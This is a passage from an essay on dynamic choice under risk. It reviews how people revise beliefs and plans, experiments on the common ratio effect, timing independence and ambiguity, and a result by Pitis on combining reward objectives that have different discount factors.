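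Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed a rule for how beliefs should change when someone discovers a new possibility. The person makes room for it by scaling down the probabilities of the possibilities they already knew about, keeping the ratios between those probabilities the same. For example, someone who thought sun was three times as likely as rain should still think so after learning that it might snow.

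She can't use the rule to work out how likely snow is. The rule is also part of a theory in which she maximises expected utility before and after the discovery, so she can add the value of snow without reconsidering how she ranked her other prospects. Someone who makes the Allais choices may have to reconsider her rankings, because a new possibility that both options share can change which option she prefers.

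### What to remember

In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) found that artificial agents face a related problem. Designers often give an agent a reward that depends only on its present state and action. Pitis describes an agent with two objectives: play, which is worth 0.5 a day with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and work, which is worth 0.3 a day with a factor of 0.9. Playing once and then always working has a total value of 3.20, more than always working (3.00) or always playing (1.00). The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow, but it faces the same choice each day and ends up always playing. Pitis proves that rewards of this kind can't in general combine objectives with different discount factors if the agent has to maximise expected utility, be dynamically consistent, and be indifferent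 whenever all its objectives are. Rewards that depend on history can meet these conditions. In the example, after one day the agent multiplies the weight on play by 0.5 and the weight on work by 0.9. Another day of play is then worth 0.25 and a day of work 0.27, so the agent chooses work. This method adds only one number per objective to the description of the agent's state.

These numbers are enough for the objectives the agent started with. Suppose it gets a new one after ten days, with a discount factor of 0.9. The new objective's weight is now about 0.35 if we discount it from the beginning, but 1 if we discount it from when it arrives. This is again the question of where the tree began, and the agent can't answer it from the numbers it has stored. Pitis suggests a compromise in which old weights gradually give way to fresh ones, but someone still has to decide how quickly. He also leaves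 open how to set the combined discount factor, which he calls a normative question.

People who condense their past into a few numbers have the same difficulty. In the habit formula, one number is enough to remember. But two women with the same number may disagree about a dish neither has tried if only one of them grew up eating chillies. A summary of the past is sufficient only for a particular range of choices, so someone who doesn't know what choices she will face can't be sure which parts of her past she can safely forget.

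### How people choose after surviving a risk

Experimenters can give people the same options after different pasts and see whether their choices differ. *Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010) reports such an experiment with 377 people at the University of Nottingham. Everyone who reached the choice could take £8 for sure or an 80% chance of £14.

One group chose immediately. A second group first had to pick one of eight squares on a screen, six of which would end the task with no prize. A third group had to pick six of the eight squares one after another, and only one square would end the task. People in the second and third groups had a 25% chance of reaching the choice. Each person made only one choice for real money, because a series of paid choices would have formed a larger decision tree.

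| Before the choice | People who reached it | Share who gambled |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | 48 | 56% |
| One risk | 50 | 48% |
| Six risks | 46 | 52% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. What they imply for Machina's rule depends on how these people ranked one-stage lotteries. In a hypothetical question, 54% preferred a 75% chance of £30 to £18 for sure. When Cubitt and colleagues cut both chances to a fifth of their original size, 88% preferred the chance of the larger prize. This pattern, called the *common ratio effect*, violates the independence axiom in much the same way as the Allais choices.

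Someone who shows this effect and follows Machina's rule should be more willing to gamble after surviving a risk, because she still counts the branch where she would have won nothing. So should a resolute person who plans before the risk by ranking whole lotteries. If most people chose in either way, the share who gambled should have risen by roughly 30 percentage points. Instead it fell from 56% to 50%, with the two groups that faced earlier risks combined. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 23 points to a rise of about 11. The experiment is therefore evidence against most people choosing in these ways, but a minority might.

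Cubitt and colleagues also considered whether good luck might make people more cautious, which could hide the effect that Machina's rule implies. They found little sign of this. Of the 144 people who made the choice, only four mentioned the past when explaining it, and people who had survived six risks gambled slightly more often than those who had survived one.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that past luck affects the risks people take. In 2008 Thierry Post and colleagues found that contestants in the game show *Deal or No Deal* took different risks after good and bad luck. But as Cubitt and colleagues point out, a contestant who has been lucky also has different prizes left and gets different offers, so contestants never face the same choice after different histories.

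Given the Nottingham result, an observer who knows how people choose between £8 and the gamble when they haven't faced an earlier risk can make a good guess about how they will choose after surviving one. But the experiment varied only what people might have lost, not what they had eaten, earned or got used to, so it doesn't show that the observer can ignore those parts of their past.

### Plans made in advance

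People's commitments are a less reliable guide to what the same people would choose later. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested four principles of dynamic choice with real money and found violations of *timing independence*, which requires someone to make the same choice whether she commits before a risk is resolved or chooses afterwards. Cubitt and colleagues note that this experiment and other earlier ones found more evidence against other principles than against node-separability.

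Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, asked how much people value the same opportunity in different forms. They had 40 students at the University of York bid in auctions for the right to play. In one game, a student had a 70% chance of getting nothing immediately. Otherwise she could choose between £4 and an 80% chance of £12. In the planned version, she had to commit to one of these before the first chance event. In the one-stage version, she chose directly between a 30% chance of £4 and a 24% chance of £12. The two other games had different prizes and probabilities. The average bids were:

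| Prizes | Choose after the risk | Commit before the risk | One stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4 or £12 | £4.51 | £2.42 | £3.92 |
| £4 or £7 | £3.30 | £1.93 | £3.24 |
| £4 or £40 | £7.77 | £4.06 | £6.99 |

The students bid much less when they had to commit in advance, even though every version offered the same final chances. Hey and Paradiso suggest that people may not want to commit because they don't know what they will want later, or because they like to put off decisions. A student with either motive has reason to value flexibility in unfamiliar settings, where she is least able to predict what she will want.

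The amounts warrant caution. In the game with the £40 prize, the better plan was worth only £2.40 on average, yet students bid £7.77 to play it. Many may have misunderstood the auction or enjoyed winning it. The statistical tests also seem to use 60 bids per game, although 40 students bidding on three versions would have made 120. Hey and Paradiso also acknowledge that a student can dislike committing herself without ever choosing differently because of it.

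Someone who satisfies the independence axiom in one-stage choices may still behave unexpectedly in a decision tree. *When Allais meets Ulysses* reports an experiment in which the same people chose in several kinds of tree. More than a quarter of them satisfied independence but violated two of the three principles that together imply it: dynamic consistency, node-separability and the reduction of compound lotteries. Two violations can cancel out when all the risks are combined into one stage, but may reappear when the stages are separated. So we can't safely infer from one-stage choices alone that someone will carry out her plans.

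### A chance to revise

Subjects in an experiment usually know the decision tree they face. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) is especially relevant to unfamiliar settings because its subjects did not. It shows what people did when they unexpectedly got a chance to revise their plans.

Each of 157 people bet on the colour of a card drawn from a bag of 200 and could win €10. The bag held 66 red cards and 134 blue and yellow ones in unknown proportions. The cards were numbered, and the mixture of colours was the same among odd and even numbers. Before the draw, everyone chose one colour to bet on if the number was odd and one if it was even. Betting on blue for odd numbers and yellow for even ones gave exactly 67 winning cards out of 200, whatever the mixture was, while betting on red for both gave 66.

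The experimenters then announced whether the number was odd or even and gave people a second choice that they had not known was coming. After the announcement, a bet on blue or yellow had an unknown chance of winning, while a bet on red still had a known one.

The researchers used separate bets on another bag to classify 51 people as averse to ambiguity. Of those who had combined blue and yellow in their original plan, 17 (77%) switched to red once they heard the announcement, and four (18%) kept to their plan. The plans covered both odd and even numbers, so a resolute person could have followed theirs, but most people judged the options afresh.

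Across all 157 people, about 66% were dynamically consistent and 73% satisfied consequentialism. The first figure is probably too high, because it includes many people who bet on red throughout. That bet was slightly worse than combining blue and yellow, and people who chose it had no reason to change later. If we don't count them as consistent, the figure falls to 39%. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that betting on red was a shortcut for avoiding unknown chances, since it takes some thought to see that blue and yellow together are safe.

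The stakes were also low, since choosing red throughout cost only about five cents on average. To test consequentialism, the researchers compared the second choice with a choice from the other bag, which a different person had filled. They had to assume that people regarded the two bags as alike, so even a test of whether people ignore the past depends on an assumption about which situations are the same.

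### Do people have a type?

If someone is naive, sophisticated or resolute by temperament, an observer could learn her type in one setting and use it to predict her choices in another. John Hey and Gianna Lotito (2009) estimated participants' attitudes to risk and asked which type best explained their choices and bids. They found that most participants were naive or resolute and very few were sophisticated. In a later experiment with a different task, Hey and Luca Panaccione (2011) found that most participants were resolute, a sizeable minority were sophisticated and few were naive.

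The results suggest that the proportions of each type depend on the task, though they don't show that anyone changed type, because different people took part. An observer would therefore need to see the same person in several tasks before relying on a label. Rabinowicz's wise chooser is resolute only when she expects to keep her resolution, which is one reason to expect variation.

The emotions an experiment produces may also matter. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) used accumulator gambles, in which people face a series of linked risks, to produce more of the hope, fear and disappointment of real gambling. The results conflicted with standard theory, but they also cast doubt on whether effects from earlier experiments hold generally. If findings don't carry over reliably between laboratory tasks, we should be careful about applying them to decisions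 about careers or marriage.

### Learning from a trader

People who lose money through inconsistent choices might become more consistent, and then apply the lesson elsewhere. Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren tested this in *Rationality Spillovers* (2003), using *preference reversals*. Suppose a woman prefers a safe bet to a risky one, but values the risky bet at $6 and the safe one at $4. A trader can sell her the risky bet for $6, swap it for the safe one she prefers, and buy that back for $4, leaving her with neither bet and $2 less than she started with.

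Cherry and colleagues exposed people to trades of this kind in a market setting while they made hypothetical choices outside it. Preference reversals became less common in both settings. People mostly changed the values they stated rather than which bets they preferred. So some discipline carries over from market choices to hypothetical ones, at least when people make both in the same experiment and the choices have a similar structure.

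It's less clear that this would make anyone's preferences over time separable. People learn from a trader by losing money to him, and the curry eater can't lose any as long as she remembers her dinners and keeps the same ranking of histories. If she saw other people lose money and decided to ignore yesterday's dinner whenever she orders, but still planned each week for variety, she would be in the same position as the woman who forgot what she had consumed at date 1. She would pay on Sunday to change Tuesday's dinner, and pay again on Tuesday to change it back.
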